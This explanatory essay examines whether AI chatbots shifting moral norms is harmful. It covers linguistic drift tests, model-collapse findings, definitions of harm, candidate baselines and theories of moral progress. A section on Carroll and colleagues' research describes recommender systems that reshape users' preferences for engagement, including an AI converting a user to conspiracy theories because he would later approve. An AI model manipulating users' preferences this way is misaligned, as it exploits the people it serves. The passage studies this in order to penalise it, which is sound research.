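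Ten of the 36 verbs clearly showed selection. They included "burn" and "spill", two of the original examples of drift, but only three of the six verbs for which Newberry and colleagues had rejected drift. For most of the 36, drift was still hard to rule out. Some results still changed with how the data were binned, and Guerrero Montero and colleagues think that some verbs' histories are simply hard to classify.

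The general finding that drift can explain many changes in language has therefore held up better than the conclusions about particular verbs. This is a problem for anyone judging an AI-driven shift, because they usually care about one particular norm. A survey with five or six waves would give only weak grounds for rejecting drift unless the trend was very steady. Sampling error adds to the difficulty, because these tests count random variation in who answered the survey as drift.

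### How AI can strengthen drift

When users copy a word that a chatbot overuses, the result is selection. But a chatbot could also change norms without favouring any of them, by reducing the number of independent sources that people copy.

Define variety as the probability that two people picked at random follow different variants. Under random copying without invention,

variety next round = (1 − 1/N) × variety now

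where N is the effective number of independent sources. Two people draw on the same source with probability 1/N, in which case they must match. Otherwise they differ as often as before. With 1,000 sources, variety takes about 693 rounds to halve. With 10 sources it takes fewer than 7.

Rare customs are especially likely to disappear by chance when there are few sources. If 1% of people follow a custom, the chance that none of 1,000 randomly chosen sources follows it is about 1 in 23,000. With 10 sources, the chance is about 90%. The custom's expected share in the next round is 1% in both cases, so there is no bias against it.

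No real population drops from 1,000 sources to 10 overnight, as in this illustration, but a smaller change can still matter. Suppose 1,000 people each take a tenth of their choices from one chatbot, and in each round it gives everyone the choice that one randomly selected person made in the round before. The chance that two people both follow the chatbot is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is ten times the 0.1% chance that they would otherwise have copied the same person. Variety now halves in a little over 60 rounds. Real chatbots vary their answers, which weakens the effect, and they also favor some answers over others, which adds selection to the drift.

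Several researchers have applied this mathematics to language models that learn from text written by earlier models. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compares rare words in such text to rare genes, which can disappear permanently by chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyzes very simple models that predict each word from the few before it. If such a model learns from a body of text, writes a replacement of the same size and then learns from that, the frequencies of single words change exactly as in the neutral model.

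Longer phrases are lost more easily. When the contexts that support a distinctive phrase disappear, the model uses shorter ones, and its prose becomes more generic. Riis illustrates this with the stories of Arthur Conan Doyle. He also treats choosing which text to publish as selection, which can preserve richer structure if publishers reward quality or novelty. He does not claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

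*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) tested how closely trained neural networks match the neutral model. Some networks lost variety more slowly than the neutral model predicts, because they gave a little probability to things absent from their training data. An image generator lost variety faster, because it concentrated on its most common outputs.

Gilestro also calculated how much fresh human data would prevent the loss. When real examples are a small minority of the training data, adding m of them in each generation preserves about 2m / (2m + 1) of the original variety. One example per generation preserves two thirds, and ten preserve 95%, regardless of the amount of machine-written text. Keeping a particular rare item takes many more real examples. If the item appears in one example in 10,000, even 10,000 real examples per generation give only a 63% chance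 of including it each time.

These numbers come from language models, not people, so they are not forecasts for human norms. Still, they suggest that a few people who get their customs from outside the chatbot could preserve much of the overall variety, even if many rare customs vanished. Whether the disappearance of those customs would be a loss depends on what the variety was good for.

If AI changes N, it also biases the test for drift. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, notes that the frequency increment test is unbiased only when population size (N) stays constant, and proposes using other, independent genes to track changes in N. For language, the equivalent would be pairs of competing words where chatbots favor neither. If the words' shares started to fluctuate more after 2022, that would suggest stronger drift.

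The method of Guerrero Montero and colleagues can also let both N and the strength of selection change at an unknown date. They tested it on Spanish spelling reforms of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and for all five groups of words it found a change in selection within 12 years of the reform. If applied to a norm that chatbots may have influenced, the method could in principle show whether selection or drift had changed, and roughly when. But it would need a long and detailed record, which few surveys of moral attitudes provide.

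### What a verdict on drift leaves open

Rejecting drift does not show that AI caused the shift. The estimated strength of selection combines everything that might favour a variant, including prestige, convenience, schooling and law. Matching the date of a shift to a suspected cause can also mislead. In two of the five Spanish cases, writers were already abandoning the old spelling quickly before the reform, so the reform probably followed the trend more than it caused it.

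We can learn more by comparing variants that differ in their exposure to a suspected cause. Guerrero Montero and colleagues suspected that speakers avoid repeating similar sounds, as in "betted". They found the irregular form gaining in 9 of 19 verbs ending in "d" or "t", but in only 7 of 34 others. We could likewise compare moral questions on which chatbots lean one way with questions on which they don't.

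Rejecting drift doesn't show that people prefer the new norm on its merits, either. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018) describes a simulation in which variants gain popularity because they have already been gaining it. This momentum can produce the familiar S-shaped curve even when the variant has no inherent advantage.

Failing to reject drift is even weaker evidence, because selection may be present but too faint to detect. Newberry and colleagues think rhyme probably gives "knit" some advantage over "knitted", but their test did not reject drift (p = 0.76). They estimated that selection, relative to drift, was about 18 times as strong for "lit" as for "knit".

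Even a shift caused by drift could be harmful, like the cruel nickname that pupils copied from one another at random. AI could also still be responsible, because people might have had fewer independent opinions to copy if many of them had asked the same chatbot.

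## Choosing what to compare the shift with

Suppose 60% of people in some country think it wrong to put an elderly parent in a care home when a son or daughter could take them in. Chatbots come into wide use, many families ask them about this, and a few years later only 45% think it wrong. Suppose also that researchers have ruled out drift and shown that the chatbots contributed. Some old people may now be worse off because their children hesitate less before putting them in a home, while some daughters who would have given up their jobs to nurse a parent are probably better off. But whether people are worse or better off depends on what the shift is compared with, and there are at least six possible comparisons.

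### Worse off than they would have been

On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, an event harms someone if they would, on balance, have been better off without it, and benefits them if they would have been worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition of harm, and it handles many cases well. For example, if a pension was going to fall by £50 a month and a minister limits the fall to £20, the minister has helped the pensioner, even though the pensioner is poorer than before.

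The account compares how people's lives go, so anyone applying it to care homes must say what the change in opinion did to particular parents and children. (People not yet born raise a separate problem, since a change in family norms can affect who is born at all.)

The counterfactual account of harm fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces an effect just before another would have produced it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if the heart attack hadn't. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe.

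Chatbots could easily produce the same situation. Say that company A's chatbot reassures users about care homes, and condemnation falls to 45%. If A had never released it, the same people would have used company B's chatbot, which gives much the same advice, and condemnation would have fallen just as far. On the counterfactual account, A's chatbot therefore harmed nobody, and neither did B's, which hardly anyone used. This is an odd result if some parents really have lost something.

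One could compare the actual world with a world that has neither chatbot. That works for judging the two companies together, but it doesn't settle how to judge A alone. It also requires a reason for removing these two products but keeping, say, the advice columns that might have taken their place.

The account also has trouble with omissions. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the counterfactual account Batman has harmed him. Similarly, if a company could have built a chatbot to talk parents out of hitting their children but never thought of it, the company would have harmed every child whose parents the chatbot might have persuaded. Most people would say that Batman and the company merely failed to provide a benefit.

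### Adding a default

Beckers and colleagues deal with preemption by using a more careful definition of causation, which lets us hold some facts as they actually were while imagining the possible cause away. In Batman's case, one such fact is that the cannonball did not kill him, since he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, B's chatbot did not change anyone's mind about care homes. If we hold that fixed and remove A's chatbot, condemnation stays higher, so A's chatbot caused it to fall.

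To deal with omissions they add a default utility. Utility here is a number from 0 to 1 for how good an outcome is for the person, and the default is the level against which to judge what they got. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome gives them less utility than the default.
2. For some alternative to the event, the event rather than the alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

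Batman's default is being alive, so the heart attack harmed him. Robin's default is having no golf clubs, and he ends up with none, so the first condition fails and he isn't harmed.

Harm is strict if it also meets a third condition, that the alternative would not actually have led to something worse. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car. Its passenger, Bob, is injured (utility 0.5), but hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely (utility 0). The default is no injury (utility 1). If the car's only other option was to do nothing, then by their definition it harmed Bob, but not strictly. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved to safety. If he is right on both counts, the harm was strict. Bob and the manufacturer agree about what happened but disagree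 about which alternatives to count, and a chatbot's critics and its developer will often disagree in the same way.

Richens and colleagues use a default action instead. They compare what happened with what would have happened had the agent done some specified thing, such as giving a patient a placebo. For a given action and outcome,

harm = the sum, over the outcomes the default action might have led to, of (probability of that outcome, given what actually happened) × max(0, its utility − the actual utility)

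The "max" means that only cases where the default would have been better count as harm, while cases where it would have been worse count separately as benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is the same. But half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. With "no treatment" as the default, the expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

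The same problem affects opinion surveys. If the share of people who condemn a behavior falls from 60% to 45%, it could be that 15% of the population softened and nobody hardened, or that 25% softened and 10% hardened, perhaps after a chatbot told them that their brother was neglecting their mother. A survey that questions different people each time would give the same figures either way, so it wouldn't reveal the hardening even if families broke up as a result.

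Richens and colleagues handle preemption by letting the analyst ignore some of an action's effects. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them, the analyst can ignore the fact that Alice's theft stopped Eve's. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had left the clubs alone, and they call this the direct harm. The total harm, which includes the effect on Eve, is zero. In other cases the total harm seems more important. If Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice can prevent it only by shooting him painlessly first, most people would want to count the torture she spared him.

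Beckers and colleagues object that choosing which effects to switch off gives the analyst too much freedom. Richens and colleagues reply that the different choices correspond to different kinds of harm, and that Beckers and colleagues' own definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning while his officer watches from the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays put and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so by Beckers and colleagues' definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

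This is a good objection, and I see no way for a single formula to satisfy everyone here.

 

Direct harm seems right for judging what company A did with its chatbot, since company B's readiness to do the same doesn't excuse A. Total harm is better for deciding whether to ban A's chatbot alone, because its users would move to B's and the harm would be the same.

Comparing an action with a default can give a harm of zero even when the action left someone much worse off. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If prescribing the standard medicine is the default, the harm is zero because the doctor did exactly that. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that nothing forces this choice of default, and that someone who wants to know what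 the drug did should compare it with no treatment. Similarly, if a developer follows every industry guideline, its chatbot may do a good deal of harm compared with having no chatbot, even though it does none compared with a typical one.

### Why both definitions leave the default open

Neither team gives a rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave it to the practitioner, just as a medical researcher must choose whether to compare a drug with a placebo or an older drug. Beckers and colleagues call leaving the choice open a feature of their definition. Their best example is a customer who leaves no tip. An American waiter depends on tips and nearly always gets them, so the default is a tip and the customer harms him. In much of Europe the default is no tip, so the same customer does not harm the waiter. The causes and utilities can be identical in the two cases, so under a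 definition that uses only those, the customer would harm both waiters or neither.

Stating the default openly also shows people what they are arguing about. Two people may disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life, yet agree on every fact and differ only on the default, in which case more facts won't resolve their disagreement.

The risk is that people can pick whichever default gives the verdict they want. A chatbot's critics will choose a high default and its developer a low one. The best protection is probably to state the default, and the reason for it, before looking at the figures.

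A norm change can alter the default used to judge it, as the tipping example shows. The American default exists because people expect tips. If chatbots persuaded Americans that tipping is optional, the default would fall, and eventually a customer who left nothing would no longer harm the waiter. By that reasoning, an AI that wore down a protective norm would also remove the grounds for complaint. Judging a change in expectations therefore requires either using the default from before the change or basing the default on something other than what people expect.

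### Six candidate baselines

**Norms from before AI models were widely used** are the easiest baseline to measure, since a survey from 2021 will often do. They also matter because people make plans around them. A widow who gave her savings to her son, expecting to live with him, has a complaint if the norm she relied on disappears. But using this baseline counts every change since 2021 as part of the shift, whatever caused it, and gives the old norms an authority they may not deserve.

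Moral language in English books changed between the 1830s and the 1990s. Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) measured this in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, using models that place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. They took 84 words for relatives, strangers, animals, landscapes and so on, and measured whether each was closer to words of concern, such as "care" and "sympathy", or to words of indifference, such as "apathy" and "neglect". The words moved towards concern, with a standardised trend of 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.18). Words for marginalised people, such as "pauper" and "disabled", moved more than words for family and allies.

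Even before chatbots existed, a researcher comparing a typical decade with an earlier one would have expected to find more language of concern in the later one. But Leach and colleagues call the upward trends generally quite modest, and differences between groups of words were usually larger. The method also can't easily separate concern for foreigners from concern about them. These trends are a reason to distrust the past as a baseline, but they don't provide a forecast for the 2020s.

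**One baseline is a continuation of the earlier trend.** This allows for change that was already under way, but the difficulty is deciding what the trend was. Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, tests forecasts against the General Social Survey, which has polled Americans since 1972. The share who said same-sex relations were "not wrong" was 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. A straight line fitted to all six figures gives about 61% for 2024. Without the 1973 figure, the line gives 66%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the 2024 survey, predicted 69%.

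The actual figure was about 55%. Attributing the whole shortfall to chatbots would put their effect at 6, 11 or 14 percentage points, depending on the forecast. None of these estimates would be good evidence that chatbots had an effect. The survey interviewed people face to face until 2020 but was mainly online by 2024, and people may be more candid online. Ghenis also discusses political backlash, which can reverse a trend without AI.

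Knowing what drives a trend helps in deciding how much of it to extend. *The Remarkable Decline of Homophobia* describes a statistical model of a change of about 46 percentage points between 1987 and 2018. The model gives a change of about 12 points when it includes only the replacement of older generations by younger ones, and about 29 when it includes only the changes that affected all generations at once. (The two don't add up to 46 because the model isn't linear in percentage points.) Generations replace each other at a fairly steady pace, so it is reasonable to extend that part of a trend, but the rest could stop in any year.

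**A world without AI** is the right comparison for measuring what AI did, and methods such as synthetic controls try to estimate it. But "without AI" can mean without one company's model, without chatbots, or without any machine learning. The choice matters because of preemption, since another company's model might have caused the same shift if the first hadn't. A world without AI also gets harder to picture every year as schools and employers reorganize around AI. And it isn't necessarily a good world, since some people would have got their advice from a bullying relative instead of a chatbot.

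**The same AI under another available policy** is a suitable baseline for questions about responsibility, because a developer usually can't choose a world without AI but can choose how its chatbot answers. Its weakness is that some other policy would nearly always have done better. Richens and colleagues make this point about medicine. If every treatment is compared with the best possible one for each patient, a treatment counts as harmful when some patients who died on it would have survived on another. Doctors don't normally call such a treatment harmful. A sensible comparison needs a policy that the developer knew about and could reasonably have adopted.

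**What people would conclude after good deliberation.** The earlier baselines can all be unjust, because people may have held a cruel norm before the models existed and might have kept it without them. This baseline is what people would think if they had the facts, heard from those affected and took their time. It avoids that problem and doesn't require an expert to decide the right answer. But nobody can observe the result. Different ways of setting up a deliberation may lead to different conclusions, and some disagreements may persist however long people deliberate. A forecast of what people will think in 2040 can't replace deliberation, because propaganda may have produced those views.

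**What people are entitled to.** If parents are entitled to a say in where they live, then a norm that lets children move them without asking falls short, regardless of what the norm was in 2021 or what any rival would have done. This baseline handles both preemption and the case of the golf clubs, to which Robin had no claim. It also protects minorities, whom a baseline built on majority opinion can overlook. But people disagree about entitlements at least as much as about norms, and some entitlements come from the norms in dispute.

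### One shift, several verdicts

In the care home example, suppose condemnation was already falling and would have reached 50% on the earlier trend. Suppose also that it would have been 55% if the chatbot had first asked users what their parent wanted, and that 40% would condemn the practice after good deliberation. These figures are all invented.

| Baseline | Share condemning | Actual share (45%) by comparison |
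|---|---|---|
| Before the models | 60% | 15 points lower |
| Earlier trend continued | 50% | 5 points lower |
| Company A's chatbot gone, company B's in its place | 45% | No difference |
| Same chatbot, other policy | 55% | 10 points lower |
| After good deliberation | 40% | 5 points higher |

A newspaper that compares the new figure with the old one will report a fall of 15 points. If the trend is a fair guide to a world without chatbots, two thirds of that fall would have happened anyway. But the trend might not be a fair guide, since something else, such as a scandal about neglect in care homes, could have reversed it.

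The 10-point gap between the two policies needs the most care. The other policy isn't neutral either, because it would have slowed a change that was already happening and left condemnation 5 points above the trend. A critic who blames the company for all 10 points is blaming it for 5 that its chatbot added and 5 that it failed to prevent. Whether the company owed anyone those last 5 points is the same question as in the golf-clubs example.

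If the standard is what people would conclude after careful deliberation, the judgment reverses. Condemnation began 20 points from that standard and is now 5 points away. The trend alone would have left it 10 points away. The other policy, which looked more responsible in the previous paragraph, would have left it 15 points away and now looks worst of the three. The company may still be partly at fault, because a chatbot could bring people close to the right answer by flattering them.

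Entitlement has no row in the table because it doesn't give a percentage. If parents are entitled to a say, we should count how many of them moved without having one. That number might have been high even when 60% of people disapproved of care homes.

Some baselines are also more precise than others. If the forecast from the trend is 50%, give or take 6 points, the chatbots may have had no effect. The fall of 15 points is much more certain, but it is weaker evidence of AI's effect.

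### An attempt to build a baseline into software

In Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*,

 the choice of baseline became part of a program's training. Their subject was recommender systems, the software that decides which videos or posts people see. A system that maximises clicks over the long run has a reason to change what users like, since some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. The team did not try to define a bad change. They named a few changes that they were prepared to trust, called them "safe shifts", and treated departures from them as suspect.

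One safe shift was no change at all from the user's initial preferences. The other was the "natural" shift, meaning the way preferences would develop if the user saw a random selection of items. These are close relatives of the first three baselines above. The distance between the actual shift and a safe one is

D = the sum, over time steps t, of the expected value of (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)

Here xₜ is the item the user picks, uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had on the safe path. Each is a list of numbers, and the product of an item and a set of preferences is how much a user with those preferences values the item. D is therefore large when people enjoy what they choose but would not have enjoyed it if their tastes had developed along the safe path.

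The team then trained a system to score well by current, initial and natural preferences, weighted equally, and tested it on simulated users. The scores below are totals over a run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Scored by | Short-sighted system | Long-run system | Long-run system with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
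| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-run system pleased its users most, but only after changing their preferences. Judged by their initial preferences, the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value. Its distance from the natural path was 8.58 (7.49 + 1.09). The penalty reduced this distance to 0.71 but also lowered the score based on current preferences by about 30%.

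The higher sum is unsurprising, since the penalised system was trained on that sum. The simulation also rewarded manipulation by design, because its users became more predictable once their tastes reached certain points. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real users may behave differently, and that a system penalised for unfamiliar changes will avoid some good ones. Showing users random posts is also a strange way to represent natural development.

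Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), a team with several of the same members, took a more sceptical view in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compared eight rules that an AI might follow when a person's preferences can change, one of them based on natural shifts. In their simplest example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than the zero it gets for leaving him alone.

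| The AI tries to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It converts Bob, because he will soon like it |
| The person at the end | It has even more reason to convert him, because his early objections don't count |
| The person at the start | It can trap people in old preferences or make their later selves miserable |
| The person they would have become without the AI | It gives up on improving on that path, and can still push people off it |
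| The person at each moment, without altering how their preferences develop | It often can do nothing |
| The person at the next step only | It serves clickbait, which pays at once and costs trust later |
| A chosen "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version of the person, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | It often can do nothing |

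The third rule fails in the case of Derek, a character the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps him at it because it still serves his earlier ambition.

Carroll and colleagues point out that, with the same numbers, the AI's influence can look sinister in one story and welcome in another. We therefore can't tell from the numbers alone which version of a person to trust. They conclude that designers must either accept systems that do very little or make hard judgements about which influence is acceptable.

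They suggest that the model could be adapted to changing social norms by replacing one person's preferences with a group's. The mathematics might carry over easily, but people who hold the old norm and people who hold the new one live side by side, whereas Bob before and Bob after never meet. The last rule would then allow a change only if both sides preferred it to no AI influence, and in the case of care homes they probably never would.

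### Checking for status quo bias

Several of these baselines favour whatever was there before the AI, which may be simple attachment to the familiar. Bostrom and Ord devised a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006), with the enhancement of human intelligence as their main example. Someone who thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, is claiming that the present level is about the best one. Since most possible levels are not the best, they owe a reason for thinking so. LessWrong's *reversal test* entry applies this to lifespan. People who oppose longer lives should either favour shorter ones or explain why the current length is ideal.

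Suppose someone thinks it harmful that condemnation of care homes fell from 60% to 45%. If they think a rise to 75% would have been good, their objection is to the practice itself, and they should argue that it is wrong. If they think a rise would have been harmful too, they need to explain what is good about 60%, other than that it was the figure in 2021.

There can be good answers. Bostrom and Ord, as quoted on LessWrong, say the test "does not show that preferring the status quo is always unjustified". A sudden move in either direction upsets plans people have already made, like those of the widow who gave away her savings. But that is a reason to prefer slow change, and it no longer applies once people have had time to adjust. Someone might also object to chatbots covertly changing people's minds in either direction. This objection passes the test easily because it concerns the method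 and doesn't depend on 60% having been the right level.

The test also works on the other baselines. People who treat the earlier trend as the standard can ask whether they would object equally to an AI that sped it up and one that slowed it down. If so, they need a reason to think society was changing at the ideal speed. The same test applies to people who use a world without AI as the standard.

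### Which baseline for which question

We can find out how much AI changed a norm by comparing the outcome with a world without AI. If there is nothing better, the earlier trend can stand in for that world. The comparison should specify exactly which AI is missing. A regulator thinking of banning one product should keep its rivals in the imagined world, while someone studying the whole industry should remove them too.

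Whether a developer acted badly depends more on the policies it could have chosen than on how things were before the shift. A fair comparison uses a policy that was known and affordable at the time, and it should separate what the chatbot contributed to the shift from what it merely failed to prevent. The past is the right baseline for the narrower purpose of finding people who relied on the old norm and may need help now that it is gone.

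These comparisons measure how far the norm moved and from where, but none of them can establish that the new norm is worse. That judgment requires a further standard, such as deliberation or entitlement. If the standard is entitlement, what people are entitled to must not depend on the norm that the AI has just changed.

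## Judging whether the new norm is better

Suppose that chatbots have made moral talk across a whole country more hedged and less condemning than it would otherwise have been. After several years of drafting messages with chatbots and asking them for advice, people who used to say "it was wrong of him to promote his cousin" now say "I can see why some people might feel uncomfortable with that". Nobody has yet shown such a shift in a real population, but it is plausible, and reasonable people would disagree about whether to welcome it.

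Philosophers who write about moral progress mostly agree on the famous examples, such as the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women, but they disagree about what made those changes improvements. The disagreement hardly matters for judging abolition, which every serious account counts as progress, but it matters a good deal for judging a new and unfamiliar change.

### What makes one moral norm better than another

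Peter Singer argues in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that morality progresses as people take more beings' interests into account. Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022) explains that Singer starts from the practice of justifying one's conduct to a group. "It was good for me" won't persuade the others, so people have to look for reasons that anyone could accept. Singer thinks that if they do this consistently, they will end up giving equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. On this view, evidence of progress would be new legal protection for people or animals whom a society used to ignore, or higher scores on the "moral expansiveness scale", which psychologists use to measure how many kinds of being someone cares about.

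Judging a new norm by whether it expands moral concern leaves out a lot. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer cites Michael Huemer's objection that the end of duelling and foot-binding was progress, although neither is easy to describe as an expansion of concern. The circle of concern can also be too wide. Courts once tried animals for crimes, and few people would want to bring that back. We need a further standard to separate good expansions from bad ones.

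Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's longer list of kinds of moral progress includes Singer's kind and what they call de-moralization, in which a society stops treating a harmless act as a moral matter. Sauer adds that this goes further than judging the act permissible, because people no longer see a moral question there. Life insurance, for example, once looked like a scandalous way of putting a price on human life, and now it is a financial product. Needless prohibitions can survive for a long time because they suit a powerful minority, or because everyone who would like to drop them thinks nobody else would.

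It is hard to show that a prohibition is needless. Sauer points out that disapproval of drug use may help people who struggle with self-control, so they would lose the most if the disapproval disappeared.

Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) treats morality as a tool that people developed for living together, so a new norm is better if it does that job better. One can compare two norms by picking a single function, such as settling quarrels over shared food, and checking how fully and how quickly people manage it under each. This is easier to observe than most moral improvements, but someone still has to define the problem, and if masters define it, a norm that keeps their servants quiet can count as an improvement.

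Bina (2023), in *Agency in progress*, proposes agency as the underlying standard. By this he means people's ability to imagine different goals and ways of living, to revise their values when they learn something new, and to act on the result without being ruled by habit or social pressure. A change is progress if it increases this ability or if people bring it about by using it. In a later article, Bina works through five cases:

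| What happens | Progress? |
|---|---|
| A lucky discovery leaves rich and poor with more agency and more well-being | Yes |
| Economic growth that nobody planned makes everyone happier but gives them no more agency | No |
| People deliberately set up a welfare programme, and the worst-off become happier | Yes |
| An authoritarian campaign leaves everyone with less agency and no happier | No |
| The better-off sink to the level of the worst-off | No |

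The second case will strike many readers as wrong. Bina also asks whether it would be progress if independent-minded people made choices that left them miserable. He replies that this is unrealistic, because misery and poverty limit what people can do, and that agency as he understands it includes the ability to take other people's interests into account. The second reply makes his standard more attractive, but it does so by putting some concern for others into his definition of agency. His view also implies that the catastrophe that killed the dinosaurs was not a change for the worse, since no agents were involved, and Singer could hardly accept that.

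Sauer counts several separate kinds of moral progress: gains in well-being, equality and liberty, expansions and contractions of the moral circle, dropping bad norms, and adopting good ones. He also includes better compliance, which means that more people follow good norms or that a society gets them to do so by gentler methods, and better moral knowledge. For example, people understand rape better now that they have given up the idea that a husband could not, by definition, rape his wife. Bina objects that including "better norms" in the list leaves open what makes a norm better. That objection is fair for some of Sauer's items, but not for well-being or liberty, which can be measured without first deciding which norms are good.

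### Milder moral language, by each standard

Whether milder language is an improvement depends partly on what people have become milder about. The table compares an unmarried couple who live together with the manager who promotes his cousin.

| Standard | Milder talk about the couple | Milder talk about the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Wider concern | Better, if neighbours now consider the couple's interests | Worse, if people forget the applicants he passed over |
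| Fewer needless prohibitions | Better, since the couple harm nobody | No gain, since the prohibition protects someone |
| Solving shared problems | Better, since there is less to quarrel about | Mixed: a calmer office, but perhaps less fair promotions |
| Greater agency | Better, since there is less pressure to conform | Mixed: colleagues may speak more freely, but applicants have fewer chances |
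| Better compliance | Does not apply, as there is no good norm to follow | Worse if nepotism increases, better if gentler criticism works as well |
| Better moral knowledge | Better than condemnation, though "there's nothing wrong with it" would be more accurate | Depends on how open the question is |

The standards nearly agree about the couple but disagree about the manager, and more facts would resolve some of that disagreement. If relatives of managers get no more promotions than before, the milder language has probably done the applicants little harm. This could happen because people can judge an act more mildly and still want it punished about as severely, as the Hong Kong experiment suggested.

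Other parts of the disagreement would remain. Suppose nepotism rises slightly and bitter disputes between colleagues fall by half. Someone who follows Kitcher has to decide whether keeping the peace or sharing out jobs fairly is the more important function, and counting disputes and promotions won't settle that. Someone who follows Singer can't just add up complaints, because the people who lost most may not know they were passed over.

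Hedging can also reflect the evidence accurately or inaccurately. A daughter who says she isn't sure whether to put her father in a care home is accurately reporting a hard question. But someone who says that "some people have concerns about slavery" badly understates the case against it. A general habit of hedging would make people more accurate about hard questions and less accurate about easy ones, so whether it improves moral knowledge overall depends on which questions people mostly talk about.

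### Better outcomes and better people

If an email program softened every cruel message before it went out, the recipients would be better off, but it's less clear that anyone would have become morally better.

Albersmeier would say that the senders have made no moral progress if they don't know what the program does. In her view only moral agents can make moral progress, so a rainstorm that ends a drought is a desirable change but not moral progress. She distinguishes three kinds of progress that agents can make. Dispositional progress is a change in someone's moral views that makes them significantly more likely to act well in circumstances they could easily meet. Actual progress is an improvement in what they do, with at least a minimal awareness that the new conduct is morally better. Impactful progress is actual progress that also improves the world.

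A sender who leaves the program running because she doesn't want to hurt people has made actual progress, and that progress is also impactful because the recipients benefit. We would have to see what she writes when the program is off to know whether she has made dispositional progress.

Sauer thinks that philosophers make too much of this distinction. He would call both kinds of change moral progress, one in a wide sense and the other in a narrow sense. He argues that very few improvements come about by luck. Even an American's chance of being killed by lightning has fallen 37-fold since the start of the twentieth century, thanks to such things as weather forecasts, safety education and medicine, which all depend on people cooperating. Buchanan and Powell hesitate to call the long decline in violence moral progress, because they think it came mainly from institutions that made it in people's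 interest to behave peacefully. Sauer replies that institutions that reliably get people to behave better are as good an example of moral progress as one could want.

He is probably right that the label doesn't matter much. But the difference matters in practice for an AI-driven shift, because politeness that comes from the software could disappear with the next update.

### The circularity objection

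All these standards come from people who are alive now or lived recently. If judges call a change progress when it moves towards their own values, they will find that history has progressed towards them, whatever happened. Jesse Prinz, whom Albersmeier quotes, calls this kind of progress "empty". Our values seem better than those of the past for the trivial reason that we hold them.

Pure chance would create the same impression of progress. If a coin toss made a norm one step stricter or one step milder in each generation, the norm would typically be about √n steps from where it began after n generations. People looking back would find their ancestors of 100 generations ago about 10 steps away, those of 25 generations ago about 5 steps away, and their parents 1 step away. To them, this would look like a long progression towards the right answer. But people 50 generations earlier could have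 told the same story about their own values, and they would probably see everything since then as decline.

With chatbots, the problem could arise within a few years. Once people have picked up milder moral language, most of them may well say in a survey that milder language is better.

Sauer's first response is that the same objection would apply to science and technology. We judge old physics by modern physics, and he asks what other criteria we could use. The comparison has limits, because an engineer from 1700 and one from today would agree about whether a bridge had collapsed, whereas people with different moral norms often disagree about what counts as a failure.

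A better response is to judge the change by standards that the earlier society already accepted. Sauer imagines a society of chess players who all wake up one morning as poker players. It would be arbitrary for them to look down on chess. Suppose instead that chess had suited only some of them, that the others had protested and asked for rules more like poker's, and that these rules had worked for more people and spread to the neighbours. The new rules would then have grown out of complaints people made under the old ones. Michele Moody-Adams similarly thinks that moral progress usually comes from understanding existing values more deeply, and seldom from discovering new ones. A firm whose handbook already promised promotion on merit can condemn its own nepotism without appealing to later standards.

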